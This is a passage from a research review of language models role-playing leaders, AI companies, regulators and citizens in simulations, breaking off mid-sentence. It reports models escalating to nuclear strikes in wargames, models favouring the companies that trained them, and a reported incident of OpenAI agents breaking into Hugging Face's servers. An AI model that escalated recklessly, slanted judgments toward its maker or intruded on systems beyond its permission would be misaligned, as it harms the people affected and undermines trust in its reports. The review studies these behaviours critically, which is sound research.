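Panda and Reddie think the training text explains the escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that aren't recorded in the training text. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, which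 was presumably trained on the same classics, was so passive without a deadline. Payne suspects that post-training made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

Payne doesn't appear to have replied to his critics, but his paper already addresses the objection that the Cold War setting led the models to act out what they had read. He argues that some historical grounding is useful, and points out that each model played both sides and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. Those differences are good evidence that the choice of model matters, but the setting could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

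The personas had some influence too. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" who uses unpredictability as a tool, and quotes it calling its own style "intuitive with bravado". That phrase comes directly from Premier Beta's profile. According to Payne's footnote, another line he uses to illustrate Gemini's approach came from a game in which Claude played both leaders. Part of what looks like Gemini's personality therefore comes from the profile. GPT-5.2 never cited unpredictability as a strategy, so the same profile affected the models' reasoning to different degrees.

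### Do the goals cause the escalation?

League and Dawson offer a third explanation, that models escalate because of the goals a game gives them. Their simulated crisis turned nuclear only when Red had an explicit objective. But they ran it just a few times, on a model they don't name, so the result isn't enough to choose between the explanations.

Payne's games give the idea some indirect support. His code never specified a leader's ultimate goal, but some of the deadline scenarios made clear what winning required. In the race for minerals, models were told that whoever controlled more territory on turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2, behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won. But the deadline scenarios also had different stories and often higher stakes, as Payne acknowledges, so something other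 than the goal may have changed its behaviour. Claude typically escalated as far as threatening cities, with or without a deadline.

More runs of the same game would not settle the matter. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario:

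| | Players choose from a menu | Players write their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| **The game sets their goals** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Players set their own goals** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Versions 1 and 2 should be the violent ones if goals cause the escalation, and versions 1 and 3 if menus cause it. The two analysts estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough, but the experiment was still a proposal in September 2026.

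Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model makes it at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two fictional nations, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models took part when the same choice was a move in a board game. A model playing a president in a wargame may make choices that it would refuse to recommend to a real president.

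### A Russia that was too calm

George Mason University's National Security Institute ran the Arctic game that Wolfe describes in November 2025, and the simulated Russia in it had the opposite fault from Payne's leaders. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0", played Russia. Its prompt combined the institutional weights and escalation penalty described earlier with a list of Russia's strategic priorities, an approach Wolfe calls a weighted behavioural model. Each turn, ChatGPT had to balance all of these and produce one national decision, with a short rationale and a one-line view from each institution.

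The NATO side had to work much harder to agree. Its fifteen players came from twelve countries and had 30 minutes each turn to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did not act, though individual countries still could.

The players found much of Russia's behaviour credible. When Norway tried to board the drilling platform, the model playing Russia sent armed coastguard vessels, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ran covert underwater operations that Moscow could deny. The attachés recognised this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action, but they disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to keep pressing, while others feared that NATO would lose the battle for public opinion.

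The simulated Russia was least convincing as a country led by a particular man. The model never used private contacts between heads of state, which the reviewers associated with Russian conduct in a crisis, and it raised the pressure almost regardless of what NATO did. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim. Corruption, delays and confusion also never interfered with its orders.

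Players also struggled to work out what Russia wanted. The rationales described what a move would achieve but not why the model chose it over the alternatives. Wolfe recommends also asking the model which options it rejected. That would give players more information, although a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the decision.

The attachés and four outside specialists judged a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The attachés might have found a Russia played by analysts just as tidy. Wolfe acknowledges that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

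She suggests giving the model a profile of the leader that includes triggers, such as humiliation, that would make it take much greater risks. The model would then probably act more like the Russia the specialists expect. But if specialists write the profile and then judge the model's play, their approval will mostly show that the model followed the profile.

In both Payne's and Wolfe's games, the simulated leaders tended to do what the rules rewarded. Payne's game gave territory to the more aggressive side, and its leaders engaged in nuclear brinkmanship. Wolfe's George Mason game penalised escalation, and its leaders were patient. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the games also used different models and only one had human opponents.

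### Legislators with life stories

The profile Wolfe recommends would be shorter than those in *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025). *Democracy-in-Silico* simulated a society of 17 characters, including a prime minister, four legislators and ten citizens, who passed laws over ten sessions. DeepSeek-R1 played most of them, and GPT-4o acted as a mediator.

Each persona included traumas, fears, secret aims and words that would make the character lose control. The sample persona is Chen Chen, a 48-year-old legislator and former peace negotiator. He saw a treaty collapse in Sudan and regrets a compromise on aid to Mali that led to preventable deaths. His greatest fear is becoming the authoritarian he swore to prevent. A 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage in the ninth were meant to put the characters under strain.

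The experiment tested the effect of political rules rather than life stories. In one version, the legislators debated freely under a minimal charter. Another added a charter of democratic principles, and a third added the mediator as well. Srinivasan and Patapati measured the results with a Power-Preservation Index. To calculate it, a program searches speeches, bills and media reports for language about grabbing power and weights each instance by severity.

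| | Minimal charter, free debate | Democratic charter, free debate | Democratic charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The index measures what the characters said, which the charter directly influenced by adding instructions to the legislators' prompts to avoid procedural manipulation and to place public welfare above their faction's survival. A lower score could simply mean that the model followed instructions about how to talk. The increase in policies enacted is a little more informative because the program counted votes, but it still shows only that simulated legislators agree more readily when a model drafts their compromises.

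Every version used detailed personas, so it is unclear whether a one-line description would have produced the same laws. The paper also gives no separate results for the prime minister. It reports averages over several runs, but the settings in its appendix list one run per combination of rules, so the reported spread is hard to interpret.

The transcripts suggest that the model often recited the personas. Chen's profile includes the belief that "Power is the only currency that matters", and he says almost exactly that in the budget debate. According to the profile, he may also call for "temporary" authoritarian measures under pressure. The paper presents his demand for emergency powers during that budget crisis as psychological decline, but the profile had already described this behavior. The long biographies also made the characters melodramatic in similar ways. In the same debate, Chen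 and a libertarian opponent each bring up a mother failed by the health system, and both threaten blackmail.

### Playing a real leader

No published study appears to have compared the choices of a model playing a named head of government with what that leader later did. The CIA's virtual presidents and prime ministers are the most direct attempt to build such personas, but the agency doesn't seem to have released any test of their accuracy. The closest public evidence is about more routine behaviour, such as politicians' votes in the European Parliament and countries' votes and statements at the United Nations.

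A proper test of whether a model can predict a leader's decisions could take years. The decisions would have to come after the model's training ended, because the model might reproduce earlier ones from its training data. Researchers would need to record its predictions in advance and compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming that the leader will do the same as last time. That rule would often be right, so the informative cases would be those where the leader changed course. A head of government may do that on a major question only a few times in a term, and a model could predict a few cases correctly by luck.

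## How do models behave as AI companies, safety teams and advocacy groups?

Unlike most simulated parties, an AI company may have trained the model that plays it. The AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, a 2026 prototype, uses this arrangement by design. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. The four companies compete to build AGI under an American and a Chinese government, which have resources and values but are not played by a model.

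### Four models play their makers

Each company has three resources: compute (chips and the electricity to run them), capital and influence. It also has four values, scored from 0 to 100, for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it accepts and how democratic it is. A turn represents one year, and a company can take up to two of seven actions in it:

- buy compute from the national supply;
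- speed up the building of power and data centres in its home country;
- invest capital for a 10% return the next year;
- build its own influence;
- publish a narrative that shifts its own or another party's values by up to 5 points;
- reduce a competitor's influence;
- lobby its government to move closer to the company's values.

In the game, a company can't delay a release, let outsiders test a model or sign an agreement. The developers list safety commitments and international agreements as possible additions, so the game doesn't yet produce any policy documents.

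Each turn has six steps:

1. National compute grows, and any scheduled event, such as new tariffs, takes effect.
2. The companies write out their reasoning and propose actions without seeing one another's plans.
3. The Jury of Alignment checks each proposal against the rules and the company's description. A company can revise twice before it forfeits the turn.
4. The program carries out the actions together and rations compute if the companies ask for too much.
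5. The Grand Jury scores the prosperity of the whole world and the alignment of each company's behaviour.
6. The MacroJury adjusts the two governments' values, and the program calculates each company's overall score.

All three juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini. DeepSeek is therefore the only company whose judges all come from its competitors.

The developers ran dozens of games, each three years long. A breakthrough in understanding how AI models work made the companies more open, while partial nationalisation of compute made them hoard resources. Games in which the companies sent each other more messages went better for the world, but the companies could always send messages, so cooperation may have led to more messages instead of resulting from them. The companies' behaviour depended heavily on the scoring rule. They bought compute and invested when it gave more weight to resources,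 and showed restraint when it gave more weight to the jury's alignment score. Payne's and Wolfe's simulated leaders similarly followed their games' incentives.

The oddest result was that DeepSeek's model, playing DeepSeek, kept acting against its assigned values by becoming more open and more democratic. The developers don't know why. They suspect that the design encourages good behaviour, since companies in the simulation always tell the truth about their actions and the juries reward alignment. The model's ordinary habits may also have overridden its persona, as Zhang and colleagues found with fictional characters. Or the assigned values may have misrepresented DeepSeek, because the developers got them by asking another language model and then adjusted some by hand.

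These observations are preliminary. The developers have done no statistical analysis, and a company can change little in three turns because values can move by only 5 points a turn. The early juries also made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing the resource limits, but newer models fixed this problem.

### Does a model favour the company that trained it?

Claude, playing Anthropic, improved the most from its starting position. Claude may be a good player, Anthropic may have started with more room to improve, or the Claude jurors may have judged it generously. Claude never played another company, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

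There is good evidence that some models favour their makers when writing about them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourably models treated bad news about their own maker than bad news about the other companies, after adjusting for how harsh each model and each story was overall. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means a model always defends its maker and always condemns the other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

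The newest models were the least partial at all four companies, though they may also have been better at recognising tests. Models that graded the answers showed no favouritism, but they weren't told which model had written each one. That finding doesn't cover the Jury of Alignment, which compares a company's reasoning with that company's description and so can presumably identify the company.

A model's partiality can also depend on the identity its prompt gives it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that did not reliably identify themselves. In a word-pairing task, GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and in 10% when the prompt identified it as a rival. The same preference affected advice about job candidates, security software and medical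 chatbots, although the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the preference. Both models are now old, and the study tested word associations and advice rather than role-play.

Swapping the models between companies would help detect favouritism in the AGI simulation. Suppose that the score of model $m$ playing company $c$ is

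$$\text{score}_{m,c} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \theta h_{m,c} + \text{chance}$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\alpha_m$ is how well the model plays any company, $\beta_c$ is how strong the company's position is, and $h_{m,c}$ is 1 if the company made the model and 0 if it didn't. The home advantage is $\theta$. When every model plays only its maker, $h$ is always 1, and no amount of data can separate $\theta$ from the other terms. With all sixteen pairings of model and company, $\theta$ is the average score of the four home pairings minus the average of the other twelve, because skill and starting position cancel out.

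Rotating the models through the four roles would cover all sixteen pairings of model and role in four line-ups. But in each line-up, either every model would play its own maker or none would, which could affect the whole game. Running all 24 possible line-ups would avoid this.

A home advantage could still come from knowledge, since Claude may know more about Anthropic than GPT does. To test this, organisers could keep the model and the company fixed and change only the model name given in the prompt. If the result changes, knowledge can't explain the difference. They could check the juries by giving them the same transcript with the company names swapped, and by rescoring each game without the judge whose maker is playing.

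In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation in which models play the strategy teams of six AI companies with invented names, as well as a regulator and several funders. Each month, a company divides its budget between research, safety and product. The researchers wanted to know what happens when the organisations that test AI keep their scoring details private. In the main runs, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping these details private narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction on ten of thirteen tests and widened it on three.

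When the researchers replaced the models with simple rules, the gap moved in the same direction on twelve of the thirteen. This strengthens their conclusion about testing, but it also means the models' skill at playing companies contributed little to the result. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and have not tested it against new real-world data.

### A developer, a regulator and a user

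*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reduces AI regulation to a game with three players. The user chooses whether to trust AI, the developer whether to follow safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce those rules or be lenient. One model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles, with no discussion between the players.

These payoffs apply when the user trusts AI and enforcement is cheap. The developer's payoff is listed first, and $b$ is the regulator's reward for catching a rule-breaker.

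| | Regulator enforces | Regulator is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Developer follows the rules | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| Developer breaks the rules | 2.5, 3 + $b$ | 4, 4 |

When the regulator is lenient, the developer gets 4 for breaking the rules and 3.5 for complying. If $b$ is less than 1, the regulator always does better by being lenient. If $b$ is more than 1, the regulator does better by enforcing the rules when the developer breaks them and by being lenient when the developer complies, so neither side settles on one strategy. The user gets 4 from using safe AI, 0 from not using AI, and either 0.8 or −0.4 from using unsafe AI, depending on the version.

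In another version, the user knows the regulator's reputation and trusts AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that becomes lenient sees its payoff fall from 3.5 to 0, so enforcement can sustain itself when it costs 0.5. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator overseeing a compliant developer gets −1, so it does better to stop enforcing, and the user stops trusting AI.

Buscemi and colleagues compared the models' choices with predictions from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy the most successful ones and occasionally make mistakes.

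| Version | Prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ignores reputation | Usually trust, rule-breaking and leniency | Mostly distrust, with mixed behaviour by developers | Similar to GPT-4o if enforcement is cheap; trust, compliance and enforcement if it is costly |
| Trust depends on reputation, cheap enforcement | Trust, compliance and enforcement | As predicted | Distrust, rule-breaking and leniency |
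| Trust depends on reputation, costly enforcement | Distrust, rule-breaking and leniency | Mostly trust and compliance | As predicted |

Some of GPT-4o's distrust was an error. When unsafe AI is still worth 0.8, trusting always gives users a higher payoff than staying away, yet the users GPT-4o played mostly stayed away when enforcement was costly. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the model's choices reflected both the payoffs and its training data about public mistrust of AI, but they didn't test this. The two models also gave opposite answers about reputation, which makes it hard to draw any lesson for real regulators.

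Over ten rounds, GPT-4o came closer to the predictions, as its developers and regulators cooperated at first and then cooperated less. Mistral's cooperation fell and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the developer aggressive or cooperative. Most of these games ended in distrust and rule-breaking whichever personality they chose, even though GPT-4o had been trusting in the same version of the game without personalities.

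The developer in this game is only a role label and a set of payoffs. It has no internal disagreement about safety. It also has no competitors, unlike the developers in the AI race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to compare models with people.

### Why a safety team is harder to play than its company

Language models have plenty of text about what AI companies do, because companies announce their products, prices and partnerships. They have less about safety teams, which work mostly in private. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, companies have a safety budget but don't run the internal tests that real companies use to make release decisions. The AGI simulation also gives each company a single player, so there is no separate head of safety who could object.

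Published safety frameworks fill part of the gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which include its reasons for continuing to develop and release models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve if those reasons depend partly on how little a model adds to existing risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised the trust to request an outside review of these reports.

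A designer can learn from such documents who is entitled to decide, but much less about how often leaders reject a safety group's advice, what staff say before the advice reaches leaders, or which objections staff drop to avoid conflict. A persona built from the framework will probably follow the official procedure. The designer then has to choose how likely the chief executive is to overrule it, and that choice may determine the outcome.

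The official account can also go out of date. Alex Goryachev relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and spread the work across other teams. This is second-hand, so a designer would need to check it before writing a persona for the head of that team.

Disputes tend to become public when people leave, and even then the facts may stay unclear. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Two of them had worked on its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated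 with METR, the outside group examining the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident and did not disclose its specific reasons. A model playing OpenAI's safety team would have to adopt one side's account or invent its own.

Safety researchers who resign add far more text to the public record than those who stay and argue their case internally. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a member of OpenAI's safety team who left and then argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. A model may therefore portray a safety researcher mainly as either the loyal author of a framework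 or a critic who is resigning, though most people on such a team are neither.

### Advocacy groups are not one character

Campaign groups publish more about what they want, because publicity is part of their work. But "an advocacy group" could mean an organisation that wants to halt AI development, one that wants companies to publish test results, or one that represents artists whose work trained the models. Such groups may depend on thousands of small donors or on one foundation. Some hold protests, some sue, and others draft amendments for legislators and avoid criticising them in public.

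These differences affect what a group would agree to. A group that relies on access to ministers may accept a weak clause that a protest movement would denounce, even if both want the same law. A group's public demands are also a poor guide to its minimum terms, because revealing what it would settle for would weaken its position. The activist in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's environmental game could show none of this behavior, because it could only campaign or save resources.

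A designer can write a separate persona for each of several named groups, with its aims, funding and usual tactics. The terms each group would accept in private would still be guesses unless someone asked the group.

### Agents that represent members of the public

The main idea of *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is to give each person an AI agent that interviews them before arguing for them in a group. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, developed the method with 368 simulated Americans and later tried it with 746 real ones.

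The agent asks an opening question and two follow-ups. It then joins four other agents in a text discussion where each sends one message per round. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy after each round and revises it in response to the next round. An agent must not attribute views to its person that the person didn't express. It can say what the person would probably accept, but it can't accept a proposal on their behalf.

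In the first experiment, 1,000 groups of agents acting for simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Only 35 included a more inventive idea that Anthis and colleagues highlight, protection for AI agents that report problems.

The simulated people then checked whether each policy included the rule they most wanted. Their own group's policy included it 90% of the time, and the policy of a group they had not joined included it 69% of the time. Much of their satisfaction therefore came from rules that nearly every group wrote.

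To create real disagreement, the researchers had groups divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to its person's:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|p_k-g_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $k$, and $g_k$ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90.

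In 5,947 discussions with agents based on five models, an agent had more influence if the person it represented told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact percentages. Agents that spoke later in the round also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, so the choice of model gave some people more influence than others.

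In a repeat with 6,000 discussions among Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group than when they did not. Each extra ten words per message added about 0.36 points. Going from 5 words to 100 would therefore add about 3.4 points, more than half the effect of having an agent in the group.

The 746 real participants each tried three methods in random order, on different topics. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent to represent them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. They considered sending an agent about as fair as joining the discussion themselves. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that it had been "steamrolled".

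Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, based on the questionnaire people filled in after each method. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final side-by-side ratings and about 40% for the ratings during the discussions. All three measures place the agents between the single model and direct participation, but the agents' advantage over the single model looks smaller on the last two.

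Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves. These agents also have more influence, so people would have two reasons to choose them, but a group of stubborn agents might agree on very little. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

The study measured satisfaction, perceived fairness and influence. No outside experts judged whether the policies were good, and no group had more than one human, so the agents' budgets can't be compared with budgets from an all-human group.

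### From individuals to organised groups

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also represent organisations, but they tested only agents that represented individuals. They told each agent in its prompt that it was meeting representatives of "the public, governments, and companies", although no agent represented a government or a company.

An individual can read a transcript and decide whether the agent got their views right, but no one person can do this for a company or campaign group. Its position comes from a board, members, lawyers and funders, and may change when they see a draft. Organisations can also do things that individuals usually can't, such as withhold a model, sue or mobilise thousands of supporters. Other parties take an organisation's position seriously partly because it has these powers, so an agent that reproduces only the organisation's opinions misses much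 of its role in a negotiation.

Participants also have to be chosen differently. Simulating public input requires a sample that resembles the population, in which no one person is essential. A simulated negotiation over a model's release has to include the company that controls the model and the groups that could block or discredit a deal, because a hundred agents representing typical citizens can't replace them.

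Interviews could still improve personas of organisations. If the company's lawyers allowed it, a head of safety could privately tell an agent which safeguards are essential and where the team disagrees. Several people from a campaign group could also brief separate agents. This would replace some of the guesswork with first-hand information.

No published study appears to have compared models with real AI safety staff or advocates facing the same decision. Former safety staff could play the same scenario as the models without revealing confidential cases. Researchers could also ask models to predict which clauses an advocacy group supported in a past government consultation, without showing them the group's submission. The submission would have to be too recent to be in the models' training text.

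## How does model play differ from human play?

Researchers have run matched comparisons between language models and other kinds of people, such as security experts and students. In a matched comparison, people and models receive the same scenario and the same options. Their play can differ in four ways:

- the average choice, meaning how often players pick each option;
- the spread, meaning how much players or teams differ from one another;
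- the reasons players give;
- the interaction, meaning how players respond to what others say and do.

A simulation can match how often real groups make a choice without showing which groups make it. Suppose half of all real campaign groups would sign a certain clause, and a model playing them signs it in half its runs. The real groups might divide according to who funds them, while the model's answers vary at random. In that case, the matching average would not help an organiser predict which groups will sign.

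Three studies cover different parts of the list: the Taiwan wargame that Lamparth and colleagues ran at Stanford; *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (March 2026), which used students' crisis simulations; and *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), which used a game about an AI race.

| | Average choice | Spread | Reasons | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan wargame | Yes, for 21 actions | Partly | No | Described without counts |
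| Student simulations | Yes | No | For models only | No |
| AI race | Yes | Yes | No | Reactions to a rival's moves, but no discussion |

### The average choice in the Taiwan wargame

The Stanford wargame is set in 2026. Small Chinese militia vessels are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired at a helicopter without damaging it. The group's commander wants to use a new AI defence system that can select targets and fire on its own. Players act as senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of state, and recommend orders to the president. The researchers designed the game so that no option, including doing nothing, is clearly best.

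In the first move, a team can choose any of seven orders. Some set when to shoot, from holding fire at all costs to firing at any Chinese vessel that comes close. Others set whether the AI or the crew picks targets and fires. By the second move, the president has turned the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese fishermen. The team then chooses from 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and a military draft.

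Lamparth and colleagues varied three details between games: how accurate the AI system was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China wanted to escalate after the deaths. The 214 human players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and formed 48 teams. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 107 experts, apparently an earlier count.) Each model simulated ten teams of six in each of the eight versions of the game, for 80 games per configuration, and wrote about 1,050 words of discussion for each move before selecting actions.

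The models were GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o from 2024. In the table, a match means the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often the model chose an action and how often the human teams did.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched, out of 21 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| A second-move action it favoured more than people did | Civilian reserve or draft | Domestic intelligence | Clandestine or special operations |
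| Did the crew's training change its choices? (It did not change people's.) | Yes | No | No |

Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 21 comparisons at the 95% level, so it can't explain the 11 for GPT-4 or the 12 for GPT-4o.

In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did, and in the second they more often chose a surge in defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the untried weapon's AI pick targets while a person decided whether to fire.

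The count does not show that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most lifelike. It weights all actions equally, even though firing at Chinese vessels could start a war and gathering intelligence at home could not. The newer models did better on another test because their choices, like people's, depended on China's attitude and not on the crew's training.

The models also differed a great deal from one another, so swapping one for another would have changed how the simulated United States behaved. GPT-3.5 fired at nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and it activated the civilian reserve or draft 52 points more often than GPT-4 and 59 points more often than GPT-4o.

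Lamparth and colleagues also report broad agreement between people and models across all 21 actions combined. Their evidence is a chart that shows people's answers, models' answers and randomly generated answers. The models' answers overlap with people's, but resembling people more than random answers do is a low standard.

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named a team's actions directly, their choices were less aggressive than people's. Writing a discussion first made their choices more aggressive and closer to the human level, while GPT-4o's choices became more aggressive than people's. The discussion also led all three models to select more actions, which moved them away from the human average.

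These two effects may be connected. The researchers scored aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, and classed 12 of the 14 second-move responses as aggressive, including deterrence and foreign intelligence. A team that selects more responses will therefore usually score as more aggressive. But longer lists can't be the whole explanation, because orders to hold fire at all costs, or until the president approved, became less common with more discussion.

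Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the comparison on newer models, so these figures describe systems that are at least two years old.

### How many human teams are enough?

An invented result shows what a study of this size can establish. Suppose 24 of 48 human teams and 64 of 80 simulated teams choose an action. The rates are 50% and 80%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The standard error measures how much that gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new teams and new runs:

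$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{48} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{80}} = \sqrt{0.0052 + 0.0020} \approx 0.085$$

The 95% interval for the gap, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 13 to 47 points. The model clearly favours the action more than people do, but the difference could be modest or very large.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 48 human teams, which contribute the 0.0052. More model runs can shrink only the 0.0020.

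| Human teams | Model runs | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80 | 13 to 47 points |
| 48 | Unlimited | 16 to 44 points |
| 96 | 80 | 17 to 43 points |

Doubling the number of human teams helps more than any number of extra model runs. Teammates make one joint decision, so the calculation has to count teams rather than people. The 214 experts at Stanford therefore supplied 48 independent answers to each question.

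Small human samples also make it easier to mistake a difference for a match. If people really chose an action 50% of the time and a model chose it 65% of the time, a study with 48 teams and 80 runs would miss the difference about six times in ten and count the action as a match. Some of GPT-3.5's 16 matches may be missed differences like this.

To show that a model plays much like people, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. With 48 human teams, half of which choose a given action, the estimated gap would be uncertain by about 14 points in each direction, even with unlimited model runs. Meeting the 10-point limit would take nearly 100 human teams even if the observed gap were zero.

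The interval also accounts only for chance. Unlimited runs would show exactly how often one model chooses the action under one prompt, but rewording the prompt could change that rate. The human players may be unrepresentative too. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards an American perspective.

### When one group supplies the human answer

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* uses newer models but a weaker human benchmark. Its human players were students in American graduate programmes, who took part in four simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group played one government or organisation and, in every round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models received the same reading material and menus.

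The table shows how often each model picked the students' action, out of 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

With three to six options, random guessing would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four models matched them clearly more often than that in the first round, but none did in the second. The researchers suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated.

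The design could have produced much of the drop by itself. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, so its 18 decisions count only in the first-round figures. Gemini agreed with the students on 34 of 63 decisions in that round. If those 34 agreements included all 18 wildfire decisions, Gemini agreed on 16 of the other 45, almost the same as its 15 of 45 in the second round. That is the most extreme case, and even it wouldn't fully explain Mistral's drop.

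The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. A model following the published prompt would have chosen for every government in both rounds in a single answer, with no first-round results to respond to.

The instructors who created the study's simulations had rated each action on a six-level scale of severity. All six models chose significantly harsher actions in the second round, and the students' choices became harsher too. Some of this escalation may have come from dropping the wildfire scenario, which gave players no hostile government to confront.

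Even the first-round figures are hard to judge, because the study appears to have only one student answer for each decision. Nobody knows how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. Gemini's 54% is about as good as a simulation can get if two groups would agree 55% of the time, but poor if they would agree 90% of the time.

The six models agreed with each other somewhat more than with the students. Agreement among the models was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding the students lowered it to 0.39. Only 6 of the 21 possible pairs include the students, so this small drop implies agreement of roughly 0.34 between the students and a typical model. On economic questions, though, ChatGPT and Gemini, like the students, favoured closer alignment with allies, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures.

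### The spread of choices

*Humans Are More Diverse* can measure how much people disagree because it draws on a game that Domingos and Han had already run with more than 300 people. Researchers can't measure this when they have only one answer per decision.

Two companies race to develop AI. In each round, both secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and also pays more in that round whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and everything else it has earned. The probability of a setback is

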